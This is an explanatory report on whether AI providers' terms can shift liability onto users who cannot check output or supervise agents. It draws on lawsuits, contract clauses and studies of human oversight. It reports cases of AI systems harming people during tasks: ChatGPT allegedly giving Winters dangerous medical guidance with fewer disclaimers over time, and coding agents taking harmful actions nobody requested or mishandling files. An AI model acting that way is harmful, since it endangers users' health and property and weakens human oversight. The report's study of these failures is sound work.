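# Can AI companies use their terms to shift risk onto users who cannot meet the conditions?

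## What do AI companies' terms ask of users?

Usage terms are the contract a person accepts to use an AI service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, including any policies the contract incorporates by reference. The company that offers the service (the provider) writes the terms, and users must accept all of them or not use the service. Much of the text covers fees, privacy and copyright, but a good part covers mistakes. Providers warn that their systems produce false answers and require users to check the output. They also hold users responsible for actions an AI agent takes on their behalf, such as sending messages or buying things, and limit what users can recover after a loss. Lawyers and courts are now working out whether such clauses relieve the provider of responsibility when ordinary users cannot in practice do what the clauses require.

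On July 22, 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over medical advice he had taken from ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. His account comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, so its claims are allegations OpenAI can contest.

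Winters fell ill in 2022 and went from doctor to doctor, feeling that most of them dismissed his symptoms. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024 for geography, politics and Bible study, and by the autumn he was asking about his own health. When he asked in October why part of his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. But by February 2025, when he asked about prostate blood test results, it interpreted them, asked about his own tests and offered to help with a treatment plan, without advising him to see a doctor. His lawyers say that the longer he used ChatGPT, the fewer disclaimers appeared. It later produced a diagnosis of dysautonomia (a disorder of the nerves that regulate such things as blood pressure) and guidance that kept him in a recliner, moving little, until he had gone through at least eight to ten more "episodes". In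 July 2025 he asked about a tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT described as "not something dangerous". Hours later, on July 13, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought that his immobility had probably caused them.

EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that OpenAI gave The New York Times two replies: its terms rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and newer models are better at recognising when a person needs professional care. The first reply concerns what Winters agreed to, while the second concerns how good the product was and comes close to conceding that the model he used was worse at recognising when he needed such care.

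Winters asked ChatGPT about his symptoms because he could not evaluate them himself. OpenAI's current terms postdate his injury, so a court would look to an earlier version, but someone in his position now would face two clauses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, provide that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before they use it. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, add that OpenAI does not intend its products for "diagnosis or treatment of any health condition".

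Other plaintiffs have brought similar suits. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued after her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* covers a plaintiff who says her business and its intellectual property suffered because she relied on ChatGPT's claim that an electronic signature it produced was legally binding. Her alleged loss is financial rather than physical, which affects the kind of claim she can bring.

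### Clauses about what users must do

Providers put both warnings and instructions into their terms, often in the same paragraph, though the law treats them differently. A warning alerts people to a danger so that they can avoid it or decline the product, while an instruction explains how to use the product safely.

OpenAI warns that "Output may not always be accurate." Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, warn more specifically that answers may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity". This warning is more useful because it names the feature that misleads people. It also acknowledges in writing that users may not be able to tell a wrong answer by looking at it.

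The companies also differ in how much checking they require. OpenAI forbids users to rely on output as a "sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice, and requires evaluation "including using human review as appropriate", which leaves users some room to judge how much checking a task deserves. Anthropic leaves less room, telling users not to rely on any output or action "without independently confirming" that it is accurate, whether it concerns a recipe or a drug dose. Read literally, the clause would remove much of the reason for asking. Few people read it that way, and presumably Anthropic does not expect them to, but a lawyer would cite the literal wording in a dispute.

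Other clauses prohibit certain uses entirely. Anthropic bars users from relying on its services to buy or sell securities. OpenAI bars the use of output "relating to a person" for any purpose with a legal or material impact on that person, and lists medical, legal, housing and employment decisions among its examples. OpenAI probably had in mind employers and landlords making decisions about other people, but the wording also covers a user who asks about her own blood test to make a medical decision.

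In October 2025 OpenAI revised its usage policies to prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Some lawyers took this for a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that mostly the wording had changed. ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked, and OpenAI said that it had not altered how the model behaved. Brenda Leong, a lawyer interviewed for the article, thought that the company meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, doubted that anyone could yet know whether this would work as a defence, but he thought it might strengthen OpenAI's position if it countersued a user for breaking the terms. He expected the rule to hurt people who represent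 themselves in court, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway.

Agents add risk because a wrong action can do harm before anyone reviews it. Anthropic makes the user responsible for "all Actions", and elsewhere warns that actions may not "operate as you intended". Together, these clauses make users answerable for actions they neither wanted nor foresaw. OpenAI's current rules are more detailed. They appear in a part of the Service terms that covers agentic features, including one called "dots". Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the agent and are responsible for what it does. They must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. If the agent spends money, they must monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or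 payment provider. For third-party apps that connect to ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users in capitals not to enable one unless they know and trust the application behind it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy, which adds two legal documents to read for each app.

### Clauses about who pays

The remaining clauses take effect after something goes wrong. A warranty is a promise about a product's quality, and in many sales the law implies one even if the seller promises nothing. A damages cap limits how much a person can recover. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. The two companies' consumer terms compare as follows.

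| | OpenAI, effective January 1, 2026 | Anthropic, effective October 8, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warranties | None; service provided "as is" | None; service provided "as is" and "as available" |
| Risk of use | Use of output is at the user's "sole risk" | Use of services, materials and actions is "solely" at the user's own risk |
| Damages excluded | Indirect, incidental, special, consequential and exemplary | All kinds, direct damages included, even if foreseeable |
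| Cap | The greater of $100 and the last 12 months' payments | The greater of $100 and the last six months' payments |
| Who must indemnify the company | Businesses and organisations | Every user |

A user with a free account could recover at most $100 from either OpenAI or Anthropic. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. That difference is negligible compared with the cost of a stay in intensive care.

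A difference in the exclusions may matter more. Anthropic's list names negligence and strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. OpenAI's section names neither, and it limits the company's total liability "under these Terms", so an injured person could argue that a claim for bodily harm does not arise under the terms. Both companies add that the limits apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI concedes that "some or all" of them may not apply in certain places. A user therefore cannot learn from the document what rights he has and would have to ask a lawyer.

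The companies' terms differ most in their indemnity clauses. Suppose a person lets an agent handle her email, and it sends a customer something false and damaging about a competitor. The competitor then sues the company that built the agent. If she was using ChatGPT as a private individual, OpenAI's consumer terms do not require her to indemnify the company. If she was using Claude, Anthropic's terms require her to cover its losses and reasonable legal fees from any claim related to her "use of, or alleged use of" the service or the agent's actions. The clause has no exception for an agent that departs from its instructions, though a court might read one into it.

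OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", which is stricter than the consumer wording. In return, OpenAI promises in its Service terms to indemnify customers of its programming interface and enterprise products if the output infringes intellectual property. The promise does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. OpenAI's consumer terms include no such promise.

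Finally, disputes go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides in place of a judge and jury. OpenAI's consumer terms require this unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account or of an update to the arbitration terms. They also bar class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together, and cover claims that arose before the terms existed. Small-claims cases are exempt.

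### How common these clauses are

Two companies' documents may not be typical. The best evidence on the wider market is *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, a survey of the terms of 86 products by two American law professors, Newman and Sawicki (2026). They combined a venture-capital firm's ranking of the fifty most visited generative AI websites with a list of products that a technology law firm's clients wanted to track, which gave 101 products. They then removed one that had shut down, eight whose makers did not appear to rely mainly on public terms, and six that raised different copyright issues. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants read and coded each set by hand, and Newman and Sawicki resolved any disagreements between them.

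Every one of the 86 products came with terms, and most of those terms protect the provider on several fronts at once:

- 84 products (97.7%) exclude or limit warranties.
- 73 (84.9%) purport to void negligence claims, often by having the user assume the risk.
- 83 (96.5%) exclude whole categories of damages, and 72 (83.7%) cap the amount.
- 75 require the user to indemnify the provider. In 60 of these, simply using the service can trigger the duty.
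- 47 (54.7%) require arbitration, and 44 (51.2%) bar class actions.
- 83 (96.5%) let one party change the terms without the other's consent.

Fixed caps on damages range from $50 to $500. Another 24 providers limit damages to whatever the user paid, which is zero for a free product. Newman and Sawicki found that mandatory arbitration was less common than in an earlier survey of firms in other online sectors, where the figure was 66%. Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant require arbitration and define "dispute" in a way that Microsoft itself describes as "as broad as it can be", but they let users sue in small-claims court and apply the law of the user's home state. Only two providers, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promised any indemnity to users whose output infringed a copyright.

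The surveyed terms are now more than eighteen months old, and both documents in the table above are newer. The survey is a count of products, so a niche image tool counts as much as ChatGPT. It also records what providers wrote, which may be more than a court would enforce. Newman and Sawicki note that firms often keep unenforceable clauses because they discourage people from claiming. The survey is good evidence that providers nearly everywhere try to avoid paying, but it does not show how many also require users to check output or supervise agents, because those duties were not counted.

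### The law in brief

A contract claim is based on a broken promise. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs, imposes duties whether or not people agree to them, such as a driver's duty to take care around pedestrians. Contract terms generally bind only the people who accepted them, so a stranger harmed by an AI agent ordinarily has not waived any rights.

Someone who did accept the terms is in a weaker position, because a contract can waive tort claims. An AI user may have given up the right to sue for a careless injury, as a gym member may do by signing a waiver. Newman and Sawicki describe a trend among American courts from treating such waivers as a matter of tort to treating them as a matter of contract, which favours providers. Under the tort approach, courts asked whether enforcing the waiver fitted public policy, a test fairly favourable to the injured person. Under the contract approach,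 they ask whether the clause is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair in how the parties agreed to it and in what it provides, which is hard to show.

In tort law, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. Under product liability, a maker is liable for injuries caused by a defective product, and the defect may lie in how it made that copy, in the design of every copy, or in the warnings and instructions. For design and warnings, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, a test close to negligence. Winters's lawyers accuse OpenAI of negligence and also describe ChatGPT as a defective product, though lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot counts as a product. Product liability mostly compensates bodily injury and property damage. A person who has only lost money, like the business owner with the electronic signature, usually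 has to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, where disclaimers and caps tend to have the most force.

All of this concerns legal liability, an obligation that a court will enforce, usually by ordering payment. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame and who ought to make amends. Someone can be liable without being to blame, as when an employer owes damages for an employee's error that no employer could have prevented. A company can also behave badly and owe nothing, because a deadline for suing passed or the evidence was too weak. A $100 cap can limit what a court awards, but it is hard to see how it could change who is to blame.

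### The argument

The case against shifting the risk in this way runs in four steps.

1. In its terms the provider sets a condition. The user must check the output, supervise the agent or keep to certain uses, and the loss is the user's if she does not.
2. The condition is unmeetable. The people foreseeably using the product cannot fulfil it at a reasonable cost, with the knowledge, time and control they have.
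3. The provider knows this, or ought to.
4. Therefore the condition does not relieve the provider of responsibility for the harm.

One argument is that a clause like OpenAI's duty to evaluate medical output, when applied to a man like Winters, resembles a lease that makes a tenant responsible for inspecting the gas boiler. The landlord knows that the tenant has no training and no key to the boiler cupboard, so he has arranged things in a way that means nobody will inspect it. Most people would not let him rely on the lease after an explosion.

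Whether users can check an answer depends on the user and the task. A pharmacist can check a dose in a minute, and a programmer can run the code. Step 2 may be true of a condition for one group of people and false for another, so it needs evidence case by case. Step 3 looks easier to support, at least for health. EMARKETER, citing OpenAI's data, reports that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or some 200 million people, send a health-related prompt in a given week. OpenAI almost certainly knows that people ask about health, though that is not quite the same as knowing that they cannot check the answers.

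Providers have a good reply at step 2, which is that many of the conditions simply prohibit a use, and anyone can comply by not asking. Winters could not evaluate a diagnosis, but he could have refrained from seeking one. But the same company controls what the product does when somebody asks anyway. According to Winters, ChatGPT answered, asked for more details and offered a treatment plan. The day after he sued, OpenAI launched a health feature, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported. A ban on a use carries less weight when the company that wrote it also builds for that use, although OpenAI could answer that supporting medical care is different from replacing it.

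Step 4 follows from the others only with an added principle, roughly that nobody can discharge a duty of care by handing it to someone known to be unable to perform it. American law has no single rule stating this principle, but narrower rules about warnings, unsafe designs, delegated duties and unfair contracts each cover part of it. Even if the condition does not apply, Winters must still prove that OpenAI was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused his embolism.

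The argument that users cannot meet the conditions does not apply to every clause. Liability caps, disclaimers and arbitration clauses apply no matter what the user did. Someone who checked every answer against a textbook and was still hurt would face the same $100 limit as someone who checked nothing. Because these clauses set no condition for the user to meet, any objection to them has to rest on other grounds.

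## What makes a condition impossible to meet in practice?

A condition is impossible to meet in practice if foreseeable users cannot meet it with reasonable effort and expense. A user can open a web page to confirm a date in a minute, but a user who has to sleep cannot supervise an agent through a whole night's work.

A condition that is merely inconvenient is not impossible to meet in practice. If a traveller gets a museum's opening hours from ChatGPT and has to confirm them on the museum's website, the check takes a minute. If she skips it, she has ignored a condition she could have met. By contrast, nobody could keep a promise that an agent will never make a mistake, whatever their skill or budget. Such conditions also count as impossible to meet, but most of the argument concerns duties that somebody could perform in principle and that ordinary users cannot perform with reasonable effort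 or expense.

American contract law has long treated some tasks as impossible even though they could physically be done. In 1911, some bridge builders agreed to take all the gravel they needed from one landowner's property in South Pasadena. The bridge used about 101,000 cubic yards. They took 50,131 from the property and got the rest elsewhere, because the remaining gravel was under water and would have cost ten or twelve times the usual amount per yard to remove. In *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (Sloss, 1916), the California Supreme Court excused them because the law treats a thing as impossible if it can be done only at an "excessive and unreasonable cost". The court added that they would not have been excused if the job had merely been more expensive than expected, or even lost them money.

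The contract doctrine of impossibility is a limited guide to AI terms. It excuses a party from a promise but doesn't make the other party liable for an injury. It also depends on the task rather than the person's abilities, so a builder who lacks a skill that other builders have is still bound by his contract. A test for user conditions has to consider the users' abilities, because the provider chooses whom to sell to.

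### How a condition can fail

The most familiar obstacle is a lack of knowledge. A tenant who cannot read Polish might ask Claude to translate a letter from her landlord. Anthropic tells her not to rely on the translation without confirming it independently, but she cannot check it against the letter herself. She could hire a translator to confirm it, but then she would not need Claude's translation.

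Other users know enough to meet a condition but lack the time. A programmer can review the code an agent writes, but if the agent changes forty files in ten minutes, the review may take her the rest of the day.

Users can run out of attention even when they have plenty of time. Suppose an AI agent emails a small firm's customers about overdue invoices and asks the owner to approve each email. She could judge any single email, but after 149 harmless ones she may approve the next without reading it, and that one may threaten the wrong customer with a lawsuit.

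Lack of control is a different problem, which users cannot fix by being more careful. Anthropic's users promise that directing Claude to take actions will not violate any law that applies to those actions. The user controls the instruction, but the model determines how to carry it out, and Anthropic may change the service at any time without notice. After a change, what a user has learned over months about which tasks she can safely delegate may no longer be true.

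Sometimes a user cannot find out whether she has complied. Newman and Sawicki found 72 products whose terms include promises by the user about rights, and half of these make users promise not to infringe anyone's copyright or other intellectual property. They call infringement by these systems "challenging if not impossible to anticipate", because the output varies unpredictably. A woman who generates a logo for her bakery cannot know whether it closely resembles a protected drawing she has never seen, and copyright law can hold her liable even if she infringes unknowingly. An image search might find a match, but failing to find one proves little. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that GitHub also requires users of its Copilot coding assistant to ensure that suggestions infringe no third party's intellectual property, privacy or other rights.

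Finally, a condition can conflict with another term. OpenAI makes users responsible for output, but it also forbids them to reverse engineer its models or to extract output "automatically or programmatically". The natural way to measure how often ChatGPT gets tax questions wrong is to write a script that asks it a thousand questions and records the answers, and doing so would seem to break the terms. I think this conflict matters little to ordinary consumers, because they can check an answer about a tax deadline by looking the deadline up, which breaks no rule, and reverse engineering the model would rarely help. It matters more to someone responsible for a pattern across many answers, such as whether the system treats two groups of job applicants alike.

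*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reaches a similar list by working out what a person needs in order to oversee an AI system effectively. The overseer must have an action available that would avert the risk, know that the risk is imminent and which action would avert it, be able to carry that action out, and want to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts staying attentive as part of being able to act. Someone who lacks only the last requirement is ignoring a condition they could meet. The list doesn't include time as a separate requirement, perhaps because professional overseers are paid for their hours.

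### Six services and their terms

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, examines how AI companies allocate these duties, from the standpoint of a consumer in the European Union. It covers six chat services: Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot from established technology companies, Mistral's Le Chat (France) and DeepSeek (China) from providers outside the United States, and ChatGPT and Claude from prominent newcomers. The researchers included a linked document only if the provider made it part of the terms. This gave them 21 documents, from one for Le Chat to seven for ChatGPT, all archived on November 6, 2025.

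They wrote 59 questions about each set. One asked who bears the liability if an output breaks the provider's rules, and the possible answers were the user, the provider, both, or no mention. Four annotators worked in six different pairings, one for each service, so that two people coded every set. They were told to record what the text states and not to interpret it. Paired annotators' records differed 86 times. In about two-thirds of those cases, one had recorded something the other had not, and in the rest they had recorded different things. An annotator with experience of legal terms then went back to the documents with each pair and settled every case. If each disagreement concerned a single question, trained readers using a form differed on roughly a quarter of the answers.

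All six providers made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules, and liable if they did not. No provider accepted liability for outputs. None explained how a user could control what the model produces, or linked to an explanation. All six could suspend or terminate an account for violations, but none set out which violations lead to which penalty. None stated how accurate its service was. Microsoft's link to the Copilot terms led to a marketing page, and the researchers found the actual terms through a web search.

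Pandit and colleagues argue that the duties are unworkable because an output depends on the model, on hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request, and on what the user typed, so nobody can attribute a bad output to the user alone. Users can only change their wording and "hope for the best". They also think the clauses may fail the European test for unfair contract terms. One of their examples is X, the company behind the Grok chatbot, which blamed users alone when Grok generated sexual images of children. This example is weaker than the others because people who set out to produce such images can stop, whatever X should have done to block them.

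The researchers did not observe any users, so their claim that consumers cannot fulfil their duties is an inference from the terms. Only experiments can show how well people check answers. The researchers did not read advertising or the notices inside the apps, and they left out guidance that providers publish elsewhere, such as help pages on checking answers. They covered six services at one date, using the versions of the documents that apply to European consumers. Some of the documents for Claude, Le Chat and ChatGPT changed soon afterwards. In March 2026 Pandit and colleagues were still analysing the new versions, though a first look suggested that several of the main problems remained. OpenAI's newer American rules for agents give some guidance on oversight.

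### What it costs to check everything

Suppose, for illustration, that an office worker gets 15 answers a day from a chatbot, each containing six claims she could check, and that each check takes three minutes. Checking everything takes 15 × 6 × 3 = 270 minutes. If each answer saves her ten minutes of work, she saves 150 minutes, so using the chatbot and checking every claim takes her two hours longer than doing the work without it.

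Checking every claim in an answer is worthwhile only if the number of claims times the minutes per check is less than the minutes the answer saves. The office worker's answers each save 10 minutes but take 18 to check. Asking fewer questions would not help her, because the checking time and the time saved would shrink in proportion. She would need shorter answers, with three claims instead of six, or checks that take less than a minute and 40 seconds.

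Most people would compromise and check a few claims. Suppose that 5% of the claims are wrong, or 4.5 a day on average, and that she picks claims at random and recognises every error she looks at.

| Claims checked, out of 90 | Minutes spent checking | Minutes gained or lost that day | Errors left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +150 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 90 | +60 | 3 |
| 50 | 150 | 0 | 2 |
| 90 | 270 | −120 | 0 |

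Checking a random third therefore misses about three of the 4.5 errors. Even if she uses the entire saving for checks, two errors a day go uncaught.

A sensible person would check the claims that matter most or look odd rather than choosing at random, and would probably do better than the table suggests. But choosing well takes knowledge, and Anthropic itself warns that detail can make a wrong answer look right. The amount an answer saves also varies. Someone who would otherwise see a lawyer may save days and several hundred dollars, which easily justifies the effort of checking, but that person is also the least able to check.

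Failing the inequality doesn't by itself make a condition impossible to meet, either. Eighteen minutes is not long to spend checking a drug dose. By Sloss's standard, a task that takes 1.8 times as long as it saves looks more like a poor use of time than an impossibility. But a provider that sells a chatbot as a way to save time can hardly expect users to check every claim. The provider can also make checking faster, and so lower *t*, by linking each claim to the passage that supports it.

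### Hard cases

Whether a condition is impossible to meet in practice depends largely on which users the provider should expect. Anthropic's clause on independent confirmation applies both to a tax accountant, who can meet it, and to a person filing a first return, who probably cannot. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until they are 18, and requires all of them to evaluate output for accuracy. Its business terms use nearly the same words, although a hospital group can hire a reviewer to do this and a 13-year-old doing homework cannot.

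Some conditions are ones that most people could meet but few do. Newman and Sawicki cite research by Bakos and others in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. Clicking a link is easy, so low compliance does not prove that a condition is impossible to meet. It is still evidence, because a task that looks trivial on one website may be a heavy burden across fifty, and reading the terms takes far longer than opening them. A provider that knows almost nobody complies may also have to plan for that, even if users could have complied.

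The hardest wording to test is OpenAI's requirement to evaluate output "including using human review as appropriate". On a lenient reading, the requirement adjusts to each user's abilities, and almost anybody can meet it. But then Winters, the man with the blood clots, could say that he reviewed the answers by reading them, and that this was appropriate for someone with no medical training. OpenAI would have little to blame him for. On a strict reading, the clause requires whatever review would have caught the error. Users cannot meet that condition in practice because they learn how much review was needed only after the harm. OpenAI cannot easily argue both that the condition is easy to meet and that Winters failed to meet it, though a court might settle on a standard in between, such as the review a reasonable layperson would make.

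### Declining the product

Providers can reply that anyone can comply with a ban on certain uses by not asking for them. They can extend this reply to every condition by arguing that a person who cannot meet one can decline the product. OpenAI tells users who disagree with a change to its terms to stop using the service.

But declining a product is not a way of checking its output. If a group of people can comply with a duty to check only by not using the product, the clause is in effect a ban on that group. The provider should be willing to say so, and would then have to explain why it signs them up. The tenant with the Polish letter would also need to know how often Claude mistranslates before she could decide whether to do without it, and none of the six providers that Pandit and colleagues studied gave an accuracy figure in its terms. An employee whose manager has told her to use an assistant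 may have no real choice.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight, involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. People can be wrong about their own responsibility, but the finding fits the common view, which the paper also describes, that responsibility requires both some causal part in the outcome and some knowledge of it. A user who could have declined had a causal part, but whether she had that knowledge depends largely on what the provider told her.

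## Can people in fact check AI output and supervise AI agents?

AI companies write their terms as if users read them, notice wrong answers and stop an agent before it does harm. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, but the best experiments cover health questions and programming. There is much less research on money or legal problems, and several of the best experiments used models that companies have since replaced.

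### Reading the terms

A user who never opens the terms can still check an answer, but she won't know that the contract makes checking her job. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that 0.2% of shoppers opened a licence agreement. Most of those shoppers read only a small part of the agreement.

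The result also weakens a common defence of standard contracts, which Bakos and colleagues called the "informed minority" hypothesis in an earlier draft (2009). It holds that if a few careful buyers refuse bad terms, competition forces sellers to offer good terms to everybody, so the other buyers need not read them. But if only one or two people in 1,000 read the terms, a seller with harsh terms loses almost no sales.

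Making the terms easier to see seems to change little. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that hardly any more people read a licence when it was more prominent, and that those who did read one were just as likely to buy the software when its terms were one-sided. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding a licence.

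These figures are more than a decade old and describe software shoppers, so the rate for chatbot users may differ. But even if 5% of ChatGPT's users read its terms, 95% would not have seen the clause on evaluating output. Users who know they should check output have presumably learned this from the short notices that chatbots show on screen.

### Spotting wrong answers

The largest experiment on lay people concerns health. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom one or two medical scenarios each and asked them to respond as if they were at home. Participants chose one of five responses, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the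 relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbot models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the stories directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

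Part of the problem was that users left out information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while the users' final lists were 38.7% correct. Users who picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random would have scored about 34%, so their own judgement added less than five percentage points.

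Sometimes a user had no way of knowing that the answer was wrong. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, the other was told to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's answer.

Bean's participants weren't ill, which may have made them less careful. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Some users did steer a chatbot away from a mistake, and one held back a detail to test the answers. The terms call for this kind of checking, but few people in the study seem to have thought of it.

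Lay people do better when asked directly whether an answer is accurate. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about common health complaints. Five of the answers were wrong. On average, 58% of people correctly rejected a wrong answer, 23% accepted it and the rest were neutral. Only 11% accepted the wrong advice about heartburn, but 27% accepted the wrong advice about chest pain, where a mistake can kill. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician, and did not randomise the order of the questions. People probably do worse in ordinary use, where nobody prompts them to doubt an answer.

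In the experiment *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay people rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

How many errors users need to catch depends on the product. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians graded 888 answers from four chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the model. A newer paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI first offered in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it sent patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for evaluation within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. Far fewer people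 would recognise ketoacidosis than a stroke, so in this test the mistakes fell where lay users were least able to notice them.

On-screen disclaimers don't seem to make people much better at checking AI output. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The measure is doubtful, since people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold one. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. Denecke and Gabarron found mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) reviews other research that found disclaimers made users more cautious, so they may well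 help some people some of the time.

### Supervising an agent

To justify a change to Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic measured how well people supervise agents. Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before running most commands. In August 2026, the company replaced this default with an automatic check that blocks risky commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the comparison behind that decision, an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the organisers swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

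Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers had little to lose in a practice environment. People protecting their own files would presumably check more carefully, but the testers also knew they were being evaluated. Even if owners caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss nearly 60%. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all of an agent's actions, while its own research found that users approve most of the dangerous ones.

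Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the changes are high-stakes.

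A second provider, Cursor, takes the same view of permission requests. Gomes and McPeak, in its *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say that people stop reading the requests carefully after enough of them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavier users hear of more incidents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which also concerns software practitioners, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or haste.

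People seem to check an AI agent's work less carefully after it succeeds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent through six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden mistake in two. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden mistake. Only six people were in that last group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but its direction matches the result of Anthropic's much larger experiment.

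Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an agent's request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a request that did not reveal what would happen. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in current products show little more than the raw command. The 290 reports come from people whose agents went wrong, so they can't show how often careful review prevents a loss.

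The same difficulty appears outside programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, although the agent displayed its steps and screenshots throughout. The log was long and repetitive. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

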